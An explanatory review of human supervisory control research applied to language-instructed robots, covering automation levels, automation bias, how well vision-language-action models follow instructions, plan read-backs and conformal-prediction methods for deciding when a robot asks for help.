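# Human Oversight of Language-Instructed Robots: What Supervisory Control Research Shows

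## Supervisory control and robots that take orders in words

In supervisory control, a person called the supervisor gives a machine goals, monitors it while it works by itself for a while, and steps in when needed. Pilots work this way with an autopilot, as do the operators of power plants, spacecraft and undersea vehicles. The supervisor may be in the same room as the machine or far away. Since the 1960s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have run experiments on what supervisors do well and badly. Their findings are now relevant to language-instructed robots, which receive their tasks in ordinary spoken or written language.

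Direct control is the opposite extreme from supervisory control, because the person's own movements drive the robot with no automatic help. Niemeyer explains in *Telerobotics* (2016) that under supervisory control the person gives high-level commands and receives high-level feedback, so the robot needs considerable intelligence to fill in the details.

### Origins in remote manipulation

Supervisory control came out of space flight. A person on Earth who steers a mechanical arm on the moon sees the result of each movement more than two seconds late, so they tend to move the arm a little, stop, and wait to see the result. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed working around this delay by putting a computer beside the arm and letting it make limited decisions under the supervision of a person on Earth.

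Brooks and Sheridan, in *Superman*, compare supervisory control to an ordinary workplace. A human supervisor plans what subordinates will do, teaches them how, monitors them, corrects them when they fall short and otherwise trusts them. Delay is not essential to supervisory control. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, points out that a gripper about to drop an object needs a quicker reaction than a distant person can supply, and that the subordinate need not be remote. The concept therefore also covers a supervisor standing next to the robot.

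One of the first experiments ran on a PDP-1 computer at MIT. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, had people use a pair of simulated jaws to pick up a block and lower it into a hole. They could work entirely by hand or use three automatic routines, one to grasp and lift the block, one to find the hole, and one to lower and release the block. The routines reduced the strain of watching more than they shortened the task, and people needed more training to use them. McCandlish also observed anecdotally that operators wanted to see the block while a routine was running, to stay confident that it was doing what they had intended.

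By 1979 Sheridan's group at MIT had formally defined supervisory control. The machine has sensors, motors and a computer, and it can make its own decisions for short periods and under restricted conditions. A person monitors it from a distance and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it. These limits on the machine determine how much the supervisor has to do, and the robots of 2026 act on their own for longer and under less restricted conditions.

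The group divided that job into four roles. Planning means that the supervisor looks things up or tries out an action on a model before committing to it. Ordering means commanding the machine to act. Monitoring means observing the machine's displays and adjusting its settings while it works, and intervening means taking direct manual control. The group also distinguished sharing control, where the person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, where one hands the task over completely to the other. Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of how much decision-making to leave to the computer.

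### SUPERMAN and its nut program

SUPERMAN was a computer-controlled arm, intended for undersea work, that Thurston Brooks built as a master's student under Sheridan. The operator could steer it by hand in several ways, such as with a replica arm whose movements the working arm copied. The operator could also program the arm and let the computer control it.

The operator programmed the system mostly through a box of sixteen buttons, nearly all of which had two functions. The operator used a knob to set quantities such as grip force, and a keyboard to enter names and corrections. To enter a position, the operator moved the arm there and pressed a button, and the computer recorded it.

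The computer had six states by Brooks and Sheridan's count, including five working states and STOP. In STANDBY, the operator had manual control and could start the other activities. In DEFINE, the computer accepted new commands, and in EDIT, the operator could change them. In EXECUTE, the computer ran the program. If the operator pulled on the controls during a run, the system went into TAKEOVER. This transition was difficult because the replica arm and the working arm were by then in different positions.

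The program that takes a nut off a bolt has fourteen lines:

| Lines | Commands | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RELATIVE | All later positions count from wherever the hand is at the start |
| 2–4 | LABEL 1, DPATH, GRASP | The hand goes to the nut and grips it with a set force |
| 5 | DPATH | The hand makes half a turn |
| 6 | INCREMENT | The hand pulls outward a fixed distance |
| 7–9 | IF FORCE, GOTO 2, GOTO 3 | If the pull meets resistance, the nut is still on and the program jumps to label 2; otherwise it jumps to label 3 |
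| 10–13 | LABEL 2, INCREMENT, OPEN, GOTO 1 | The hand moves back, lets go and begins another turn |
| 14 | LABEL 3 | The nut is off |

Anyone who knows the commands can read this program and predict what the arm will do. The number of turns depends on the bolt, but both branches are written out. The operator could run it one line at a time, while a pair of arrowheads on the screen marked the current line. A second short program dropped the nut into a box, and the operator could join the two programs and assign them to a single button.

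SUPERMAN had no computer vision, so its program could not find the nut. The operator steered the hand to the nut before pressing the button, so the computer never had to determine which nut to remove.

Brooks compared manual and supervisory control on six tasks, including fetching a tool, opening a valve and digging with a shovel, with no communication delay. Supervisory control helped most when the manual control was clumsy, such as a joystick or a set of switches. It rarely helped people who had the replica arm with force feedback, which pushes back on the operator's hand when the working arm touches something. Only a few trained people did each task, so the exact gains deserve little weight. When sorting thirteen blocks into two buckets by size, people using the automatic routine occasionally pressed the wrong button, and the arm followed the mistaken order and took the block to the wrong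 bucket.

Brooks and Sheridan called SUPERMAN's command language explicit because the person specifies every step. With an implicit language, the person would order "open the valve" and the machine would work out the steps. They expected a gradual move toward implicit languages as computers came to plan as fast as people. They were less enthusiastic about natural conversation, noting that pilots and surgeons deliberately restrict their speech to be precise. McCandlish had earlier quoted the paradox that the closer a command language comes to human speech, the harder people must work to fit what they mean to what the formal system can accept.

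### How a robot acts on a sentence in 2026

Today's robots take implicit commands in natural speech, and a model now interprets them. An instruction typically passes through three layers. A model called the planner splits the instruction into steps. It sends each step either to a library of ready-made skills or to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A motor controller then converts the requested movement into signals for the joints and, on a humanoid, keeps the body balanced.

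Google DeepMind released both upper layers on July 30, 2026. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for embodied reasoning) is the planner, and Gemini Robotics 2 is the VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid, Apollo 2, that is told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin.

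Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text as the model's only output, so ER 2 cannot move a robot's joints by itself. Developers therefore give it tools to call, such as a VLA or a navigation program, and stream video, audio and text to it, as Hansen and Xu describe in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). ER 2 calls a tool for the first step, checks the video to see whether the step is complete, then calls a tool for the next step or orders a retry. It can work out the next step while the robot is still moving. Hansen and Xu also tested ER 2 with a person in place of the VLA. The model directed the task while the person steered the robot remotely, reversing the roles of person and machine in the 1967 arrangement.

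Much depends on whether the planner can tell how far a task has progressed. ER 2 correctly identified which fifth of a task a video frame came from 57.4 percent of the time. It scored higher, 91.3 percent, at finding the moment of a particular event, such as the point to stop pouring coffee. A supervisor whose screen shows only the planner's estimate of progress will be misled when that estimate is wrong.

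The VLA below the planner is harder to inspect. According to *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026), *π0*, a well-known VLA from Physical Intelligence, starts from a model that has already learned about objects and words from internet data. Its engineers added a part that generates continuous movement by flow matching, a method that turns random numbers step by step into a usable motion. Models of this family commonly output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before or while the model computes the next. Engineers can record the model's inputs and outputs, but the computation behind a given movement is spread across a vast number of numerical weights, and nothing inside the network corresponds to a line like GRASP or OPEN.

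Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked in *HomeBody* whether a robot needs a learned VLA. Their system, from Stanford and Caltech, connects OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT Astra directly to a handful of skills on a Unitree G1 humanoid: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer, and pick from a drawer. The robot first explores the room and records camera images, laser scans and its own joint positions. Astra uses these data to build a simulated copy of the room, which serves as a memory of whatever is out of view. When given an instruction, Astra calls a skill with a target, receives the outcome, and chooses the next call.

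In a kitchen that was new to the system, the robot gathered coffee bags and discarded spoiled milk and juice cartons. It also fetched medicine from a closed drawer after someone asked for it without saying where it was. These two filmed tasks show that the design can work, but not how often it fails. The robot was also slow, and the clip of it picking an object from a drawer is sped up 4 to 14 times.

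The planner is becoming a replaceable part. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home for testing assistants, uses six models in turn as the planner, including ER 2 and Astra, all with the same basic prompt. Changing the planner can change how a robot responds to an order even though the robot looks the same.

### What changed for the supervisor

Each SUPERMAN command had one fixed meaning, and the operator could read the whole program before the arm moved. Robots that take orders in ordinary language are harder to check, because a sentence has several possible meanings and nobody can read a learned policy line by line. HomeBody is easier to follow than a VLA, since a call to pick up a particular carton is about as clear as a SUPERMAN command, but the full list of calls exists only once the task is over. The same is true of a planner prompt in *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated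 Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026), under which the model plans one action at a time and waits for the robot to carry it out before planning the next. The output has a field for a question to a human, so the supervisor can at least give input when that field is used.

Explanations are a partial substitute for a readable program. Google DeepMind advertises on its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, that the robot can explain its approach as it works and that users can redirect it without technical language. But the explanation is also a model output. It may correctly describe the robot's next movement, but it does not produce that movement.

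The division of labor has shifted too. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes how SUPERMAN's operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task while the machine handled the well-defined ones. A robot that enters an unfamiliar kitchen with a loosely worded order handles much of the unpredictable part itself, so the supervisor has to judge choices the robot has already made.

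A hypothetical kitchen robot is told to "clear the counter and throw away anything that has gone bad" while a remote person oversees it through its cameras. On the counter are dirty plates, a kettle, a carton of milk one day past its date, some blue cheese, and a bowl of sourdough starter, which normally smells sour. Clearing the counter might mean removing only the plates or removing everything, including the kettle. "Gone bad" might mean past the printed date or unfit to eat, and a camera cannot show how the milk smells. The planner chooses an interpretation and outputs a step, the VLA or a skill lifts the bowl, and the starter goes into the bin. No part has malfunctioned, and on the supervisor's screen the robot appears to be tidying up competently, much as SUPERMAN's arm must have appeared to be working correctly while it moved toward the wrong bucket.

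Formally, this supervisor still has all four roles from 1979. They could ask for the list of things to discard before the robot starts, reword the order, watch the bowl, or stop the arm before it reaches the bin. But they might be looking at another robot, see the bowl and not know what is in it, or press stop two seconds late. Oversight is nominal when the person assigned to it cannot notice, understand or change what matters in time. What would this person need from the robot and from the job for the oversight to be real?

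## Deciding what the robot may do on its own

The supervisor's first chance to save the sourdough starter comes before the robot moves. Someone has to decide which steps the robot may take freely, which it must announce first so that the supervisor can veto them, and which need approval. The manufacturer may build these rules into the software, an employer may write them into a procedure, or the supervisor may set them for a single task. If nobody decides, the robot does whatever the planner outputs.

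### Levels and stages of automation

Later authors usually give Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978 in a shortened form, roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
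| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

For the kitchen robot, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. At both levels, the supervisor may see the same message saying that the robot is about to empty the bowl into the bin. But if the supervisor is busy with another screen, a robot at level 5 waits, while one at level 6 throws the starter away. A veto protects the starter only if someone is watching and can decide before time runs out. Requiring approval protects it even when the supervisor is inattentive, but the robot will spend a lot of time waiting.

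In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a machine's work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In the kitchen, the robot acquires information when its cameras pick out the bowl and the date on the milk carton. It analyzes that information when the planner infers that the bowl contains spoiled dough, and it decides when the planner selects the bin over the fridge. It acts when the arm lifts the bowl and tips it. By ordering the robot to clear the counter, the owner hands over all four stages. The owner could instead take back only the third and choose where the bowl goes, while the robot still finds the bowl and carries it.

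These stages are harder to separate in a real robot. A VLA has no obvious point between seeing and moving where other software could hold a decision for approval. The planner is easier to interrupt, because ordinary software can hold each of its calls until a person answers. This only works if the steps are small. If the planner passes "clear the counter" to the VLA as one step, the decision about the bowl happens inside the VLA, where no one can approve it.

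### What people gain and lose with more automation

There are good reasons to let the robot do a lot on its own. When Brooks and Sheridan compared manual and supervisory control, seven people did 680 runs in total across the six tasks. Brooks was one of them and had over 200 hours of practice. Four others had trained for about 20 hours on average, and two for only three hours. People made fewer errors under supervisory control in every comparison, and the untrained people saved more time than the trained ones. People complained of fatigue and boredom during the manual runs and needed rests, but did the supervisory runs back to back without complaint. Brooks and Sheridan noticed this difference only afterwards and did not test it. The samples were small, with three people on each of four tasks and a single person on the valve and the digging. Nobody made the automatic routines fail on purpose,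 so the experiment measured the benefits of automation that works.

Later researchers also studied what happens when automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the lumberjack effect, in which a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. They compare this trade-off to felling trees, since the highest trees fall the hardest. The degree of automation rises when a machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages.

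Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
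|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The correlations show how consistently each measure rose or fell, but not how many seconds or mistakes a breakdown added. The workload result was also mixed, since more automation made the work feel harder in two of the twelve experiments.

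The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analyzing information to choosing the action. The correlation there was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Not all six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 comes from very little data. A plausible explanation is that people keep track of a situation better when they choose the actions themselves.

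Two of the 18 experiments come fairly close to robot supervision. In 2000, David Kaber and colleagues studied people operating a simulated telerobot that handled nuclear material, as their only task. At higher levels of automation, routine performance was somewhat better (+0.32) and workload was lower (−0.78), but people recovered less well from failures (−0.41) and had less situation awareness (−0.63). Li, Wickens and colleagues varied the stage of automation in a simulated robot-arm task. In their data, the correlation was +1 for routine performance and −1 for both workload and situation awareness, but perfect correlations are easy to get when there are only a few conditions to rank.

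### The dispute over expert operators

Most of these experiments tested students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four that tested other groups and found little sign of the trade-off. In one with air traffic controllers, every correlation was zero. They concluded that the meta-analysis may apply to simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but gives designers of complex workplaces little guidance.

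Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures in a full-scale plant simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness increased with automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

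Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the computer support kept working. The awareness test asked which plant parameters were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall* and stood by their skeptical conclusion.

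The objection about the valve matters most for robots. In the kitchen, the automation itself fails, because the planner misclassifies a living culture as spoiled food. Wickens and colleagues count a support system that suggests wrong steps as an automation failure, and the nuclear crews never faced one. But the meta-analysis is not a close match either, because it measures recovery after complete breakdowns, when people had to do the task by hand, whereas the kitchen robot keeps working smoothly.

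Skraaning and Jamieson have since argued that experimenters use too narrow a range of failures. None of the fifteen commentaries on their argument defended the usual practice as realistic. One of them reviewed research on automated driving and found only two studies that included what Skraaning and Jamieson call a systemic failure, such as a bad sensor reading that triggers the wrong automatic function.

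So the trade-off has reasonable support for novices doing simple tasks, but whether it holds for experts remains open. A householder, or a remote worker in their first week, is more like the students than like a licensed nuclear crew. Until experiments test these users, it is safer to assume that the trade-off applies to them.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels of automation are a good basis for rules. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that had based their autopilot policies on a fixed ranking of levels. Several dropped this approach after finding that pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not fit a ranking. A household robot has the same problem because no single level suits both the plates and the starter, so it makes more sense to set the level for each kind of step.

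### The work that remains for the person

Automation also changes what kind of work is left. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting them. The operator is also supposed to monitor the machine, and to take over or call someone more experienced when it goes wrong. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains that monitoring takes skill, because an unskilled person would not know what to look for.

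Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's further point that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. In the kitchen, the robot carries the plates and leaves the supervisor to decide about the bowl, the blue cheese and perhaps a jar with no label. Someone clearing the counter would notice the flour beside the bowl and smell the dough when they picked the bowl up. The remote supervisor may see only a picture of a bowl, after half an hour in which nothing needed their attention.

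The other problem is that supervisors get too little practice. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes Bainbridge's warning that physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them, which matters most when a supervisor has to take direct control. Judgment may fade too, because a remote worker who sees only the odd cases has little chance to learn what an ordinary kitchen looks like. Requests for approval therefore need to include context, such as a view of the whole counter and the robot's reason for proposing to throw something away.

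### Sorting the robot's steps

The evidence favors having a person make the choice when a mistake would be serious, and letting the robot decide everything else. A workable rule can be based on how easily someone can undo the step, how much harm it would do if wrong, and how long the robot can wait for an answer. Steps that are easy to undo and nearly harmless need no permission. If a mistaken step would be a nuisance, the robot should announce it first and allow time for a veto. A step that nobody can undo, or that could do serious harm, needs approval as long as waiting is safe. If waiting is dangerous, the robot should take the smallest step that removes the danger and report it immediately.

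Three of the four actions below come from the kitchen example, and the fourth supposes that someone has left a pan on the stove.

| Action | Undoing it | Harm if wrong | While the robot waits | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a plate to the sink | Easy | A chipped plate | Nothing happens | Do it freely |
| Put the cold kettle in a cupboard | Easy, once someone finds it | Annoyance | Nothing happens | Announce it and allow a veto |
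| Empty the sourdough starter into the bin | Impossible | Loss of a culture that someone may have kept for years | Nothing happens | Wait for approval |
| Turn off the burner under a smoking pan | Easy | A late dinner | The pan may catch fire | Act, then report |

What the robot may do on its own depends on the circumstances. It should not move a kettle of boiling water without approval, because a spill could scald someone. If a pan is smoking, the robot may turn off the burner without approval, but it still needs approval to carry the hot pan across the room.

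The starter shows a weakness in the rule. The planner has misclassified it as spoiled food, so if the planner also estimates the harm of discarding it, its estimate will be zero. The robot would then skip the approval request when the supervisor most needs it. It is safer to base approval on the type of action, so that putting anything in the bin or down the drain requires approval, however the planner has classified it. In a system like HomeBody, ordinary software could check each skill call for these actions. The supervisor would have to answer a few needless questions about sour milk, but that is better than losing the starter.

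### Whether people keep reading what they approve

One objection to frequent approval requests is that people who approve things all day stop checking them. Suppose the robot asks before each of 60 steps, and one of those steps is a mistake. A supervisor who clicks yes every time without looking will be right 59 times and finish the job faster. With each harmless request, the supervisor learns to say yes. This can lead to automation bias, which means relying on an automatic system's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

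In an air traffic control simulation reported in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants had both a simple aid that highlighted aircraft and a more advanced form of automation. They were worse at noticing failures of the advanced automation when the highlighting failed too, which suggests that they relied on the highlighting to know where to look. An approval screen could cause the same problem. If the planner outlines in red everything it classifies as spoiled, then whenever it misjudges an item, both the outline and the request for approval will wrongly indicate that the item should be thrown away.

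Military aviation offers some evidence in favor of approvals. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation with a version in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster in monitoring when they kept that decision. However, releasing a weapon is a much more serious decision than letting a robot move one plate after another, so the result may not apply to routine approvals. The study also doesn't show how many approvals a person can give in a day before they stop checking.

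Still, they suggest asking rarely and about things that matter. Under the rule above, the kitchen robot would ask before discarding the milk, the cheese or the starter, rather than at each of the 60 steps. The right answer to at least one of those questions is no, and having to say no that often gives the supervisor a reason to keep paying attention.

How the robot asks probably matters too. It could put the doubtful items on a tray, send a photograph with nothing marked, and ask which ones to throw away. This would move the decision from level 5 to level 2, where the person chooses from the options instead of confirming a recommendation. It would also replace several interruptions with one. In a trial, the manufacturer could test whether supervisors look at the photograph by occasionally adding car keys to the tray and counting how many supervisors tell the robot to throw the keys away.

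## Giving the instruction and checking what the robot understood

Approval rules help only if the robot has roughly understood the job. An instruction can go wrong at three points between the owner giving it and the robot acting on it, and each needs a different remedy.

The instruction itself may be ambiguous. For example, it may be unclear whether "gone bad" covers the milk that is one day past its date. A better planner would not help, because the answer depends on whether this owner would still drink it.

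The planner may also misread a clear instruction. Suppose the owner adds, "but keep my sourdough starter." A baker would recognize the bowl of starter at once, but the planner mistakes the gray paste in it for old porridge, finds no starter on the counter, and sends the VLA the step "put the bowl in the bin."

The VLA can also fail to follow a correct instruction from the planner. For example, the planner outputs "put the bowl in the fridge," but the arm carries the bowl to the bin, perhaps because bowls of leftovers usually went there in the training data.

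The starter is lost either way, but a supervisor who sees the planner's steps has a chance to catch an ambiguity or a misreading before the arm moves. When a VLA disregards its instruction, the supervisor can find out only once the arm is moving. How far a supervisor can rely on the plan therefore depends on how well VLAs follow it.

### How well VLAs follow their instructions

In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) gave a robot arm four tabletop tasks, each worded two ways. The arm ran π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, with no extra training on these tasks. Each percentage below comes from 30 runs.

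| Task | What changed in the wording | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort two cubes into two baskets | "Similar color baskets" instead of a named basket for each cube | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Put a cube in a mug and the mug in a basket | No colors, and "bin" for the basket | 36.7% | 16.7% |
| Put a bowl on a microwave and close its door | "Oven" for the microwave | 73.3% | 66.7% |
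| Put a marker and a block on a plate | "Pen" for the marker and "bowl" for the plate | 33.3% | 30.0% |

Sorting fell from 17 successes to 2. The last two tasks changed by only one or two runs, which could easily be chance. Part of the drop in sorting may come from vaguer wording. The cubes were green and red and the baskets blue and orange, so the VLA had to work out from "similar color" that green belongs with blue. The percentages also count every kind of failure, so a cube that slips out of the gripper counts the same as one in the wrong basket.

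Jeong and colleagues got a more informative result by changing the instructions and leaving the VLA unchanged. They trained a second model to watch the cameras and rewrite the instruction as the robot worked. To find good phrasings, they generated 16 rewordings of each sequence of commands, ran them on the robot, and kept what worked best. With this model choosing the words, the score on the sorting task rose from 56.7 to 93.3 percent. The VLA already had the skill, but the original wording often failed to elicit it. It is hard to predict which phrasing will work, so a supervisor who rewords an order after a failure is mostly guessing. If a robot has a rewriting model, its log should record both the owner's words and the words the VLA received.

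Simulated benchmarks allow many more runs, and they also show that a robot can succeed without using the instruction. LIBERO is a widely used set of tabletop tasks in four groups: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied these tasks in seven ways, such as moving the camera, dimming the light or rewording the instruction. With reworded instructions, an early VLA called OpenVLA succeeded 23.0 percent of the time. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 79.5 percent of the time, but its score was 99.0 percent on the Object tasks and only 53.2 percent on the Goal tasks.

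All the Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. In the other groups, it can apparently infer much of the task from the scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with one generic command, such as "do something." The VLA π0, combined with the paper's own steering method, still completed 96.2 percent of the Object tasks, 79.0 percent of the Spatial tasks and 69.4 percent of the Long tasks, but only 5.4 percent of the Goal tasks. A kitchen counter is more like the Goal group, since an owner could give many different orders about the same objects.

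Newer models score higher on reworded instructions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9 percent for a model called ABot-M0 over 1,537 variants, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2 percent for its own model. Both scores are averages across the groups, so they include many tasks that a model might complete without reading the instruction. They probably overstate how well the models would distinguish two orders about the same bowl.

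Changing the instruction partway through a task is a harder test, because the scene then suggests a different task from the one in the new instruction. Chen, Tian and colleagues tested this in *ReSteer* (2026) with three VLAs on the ten Goal tasks. Each VLA completed more than 90 percent of the tasks when given them one at a time. The team then switched the instruction at various moments during a task, with ten runs for each combination of moment and new instruction. On average, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 25 percent of the time, MolmoAct 30 percent and π0.5 40 percent.

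Another test used a real arm in a mock kitchen, with four tasks and three switches between them. After extra training on those tasks, the π0.5 model succeeded at 90 percent of single tasks but only 33 percent of switches. In one failure, the arm held on to a tea bag after the order changed to moving a bowl. In another, it put the bowl on the shelf when the new order was to put it in the sink.

Chen and colleagues trace this to the training data. A typical demonstration has one instruction from start to finish. Once the arm is halfway to the oven, the camera image is enough to predict the next movement, and the model learns to neglect the words. They measure the effect with conditional mutual information:

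I(A; L | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, L)

Here A is the robot's action, L the instruction and S the current situation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula calculates how much knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about what the robot will do.

Suppose the owner is equally likely to say "fridge" or "bin." The instruction removes one bit of uncertainty about where the bowl will go if the robot always obeys, and none if the robot always puts the bowl in the bin. If the robot puts the bowl in the bin 90 percent of the time when the owner says "bin" and 70 percent of the time when the owner says "fridge," the instruction removes only about 0.05 bits. Someone who only ever asked for the bin would see this robot comply 90 percent of the time and think it was obedient.

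Across the models they compared, this measure correlated at 0.74 with success at switching tasks, so engineers can use it to look for situations where a VLA barely responds to words. The team then generated movements that start partway through one task and lead into another, and added them to the training data. In the mock kitchen, successful switches rose from 33 to 73 percent, while single-task success fell from 90 to 85 percent. Training can therefore at least partly fix poor switching, which matters for anyone who hopes to correct a robot by speaking to it while it moves.

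### Reading the plan back

A pilot repeats a clearance to the air traffic controller, who listens for mistakes. A robot can also repeat an instruction before it starts, but this shows only that it heard the words. If it replies, "I will clear the counter and throw away anything that has gone bad," the owner still doesn't know which items it will throw away.

A useful read-back lists what the planner has decided. For the kitchen robot, it could be:

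- Bin: milk, blue cheese, bowl of old porridge
- Sink: dirty plates
- Cupboard: kettle

The list lets the owner see that the planner has misidentified the starter. It also shows ambiguities the owner had not noticed, such as whether clearing the counter includes moving the kettle.

To produce the list, the robot looks over the counter before touching anything, and the planner assigns each object a destination. The owner reads the list next to an unmarked photograph and corrects it. Ordinary software then stores the corrected list and blocks any later step that contradicts it. Without this block, a planner that chooses one step at a time, like HomeBody's, could depart from the approved plan. If the robot finds a jar behind the kettle, it has to add the jar to the list and check again.

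Read-backs have the same weakness as approval requests, since people skim long lists. Listing the items bound for the bin first at least draws attention to the mistakes that nobody can undo.

### Deciding when to ask a question

A read-back relies on the owner to spot the problem. The robot could instead ask about anything it is unsure of, but then it needs a way to decide when it is unsure enough to ask. Language models can assign high confidence to wrong answers, so a fixed rule such as "ask below 80 percent confidence" has no known error rate.

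*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) proposes a solution called KnowNo. In one example, a person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The planner writes several possible next steps as a multiple-choice question, including an option for "none of these," and the language model gives each answer a score. KnowNo then uses a statistical method, conformal prediction, to discard the unlikely answers. The robot acts if only one answer is left and asks for help if there are several.

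The method first needs a set of calibration cases, which are past situations where a person has marked the right answer. For each case, the shortfall is 1 minus the score the model gave to the right answer. A large shortfall means the model scored another answer higher.

Suppose the manufacturer has 19 calibration cases and accepts a 10 percent error rate. It sorts the shortfalls from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 18. If the 18th shortfall is 0.70, the robot keeps every answer that scores at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. For a 5 percent error rate, the position is 19. If the 19th shortfall is 0.91, the robot keeps every answer that scores at least 0.09.

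Now the robot has to decide what to do with the bowl:

| Next step | Score | Kept at 10% error | Kept at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put it in the bin | 0.48 | Yes | Yes |
| Put it in the fridge | 0.37 | Yes | Yes |
| Leave it on the counter | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| None of these | 0.05 | No | No |

At a 10 percent error rate, two answers are left, so the robot asks whether the bowl should go in the bin or the fridge. At 5 percent, it also offers to leave the bowl where it is. For a dirty plate, the sink might score 0.92 and nothing else above 0.05, and the robot would go ahead without asking at either error rate. A stricter error rate means more questions and requires more data. A 1 percent error rate needs at least 99 calibration cases. With fewer, the method has to keep every answer, and the robot asks every time.

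The stated error rate follows from how the shortfalls rank. If the new situation is like the calibration cases, its shortfall is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration shortfall is therefore at least 18 in 20, or 90 percent. When it is no larger, the robot keeps the right answer on its list. This holds even if the model's scores are bad, though bad scores lead to longer lists and more questions.

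The promised error rate depends on new situations resembling the calibration data, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. A manufacturer that calibrates its robot in tidy test kitchens can't promise the same rate in a home full of jars of fermenting food.

The 90 percent is also an average over all situations. If starters are rare in the calibration data, the robot could get every one of them wrong and still be right 90 percent of the time overall. It would help to calibrate a household robot separately for things that owners would hate to lose. Jeong and colleagues did something similar for their rewriting model, which sometimes made the robot do worse. They trained another component to predict whether rewriting would help, then set its threshold using only cases in which rewriting had done harm, aiming to let through at most 10 percent of harmful rewrites. The rate fell from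 38.9 to 9.3 percent in simulation and from 61.1 to 2.2 percent on the real arm. Even with separate calibration, the approval rule for the bin should still apply, however high the score.

### Commands at several levels of detail

Even after a clarifying question settles what the owner wants, the robot's vision-language-action model (VLA) may need the request in different words. Hi Robot, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, pairs a planner with a VLA to handle open-ended requests. If someone asks for a vegetarian sandwich, the planner looks at the ingredients and sends the VLA one short command at a time, such as one to pick up a slice of bread. If the person then makes a remark like "that's not trash," the planner can change the next command.

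Short commands don't always give the planner enough control. When the task is to put a hammer on a towel, the planner may see that the arm is reaching for a toy vegetable instead. If all it can do is repeat "reach for the hammer," the arm is likely to make the same mistake again. This example comes from Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), a separate project from ReSteer. They trained VLAs to accept commands at several levels of detail:

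| Type of command | Example in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the bowl in the fridge |
| Subtask | Reach for the bowl |
| Motion | Move left and close the gripper |
| Trace | Move the gripper along these points in the image |
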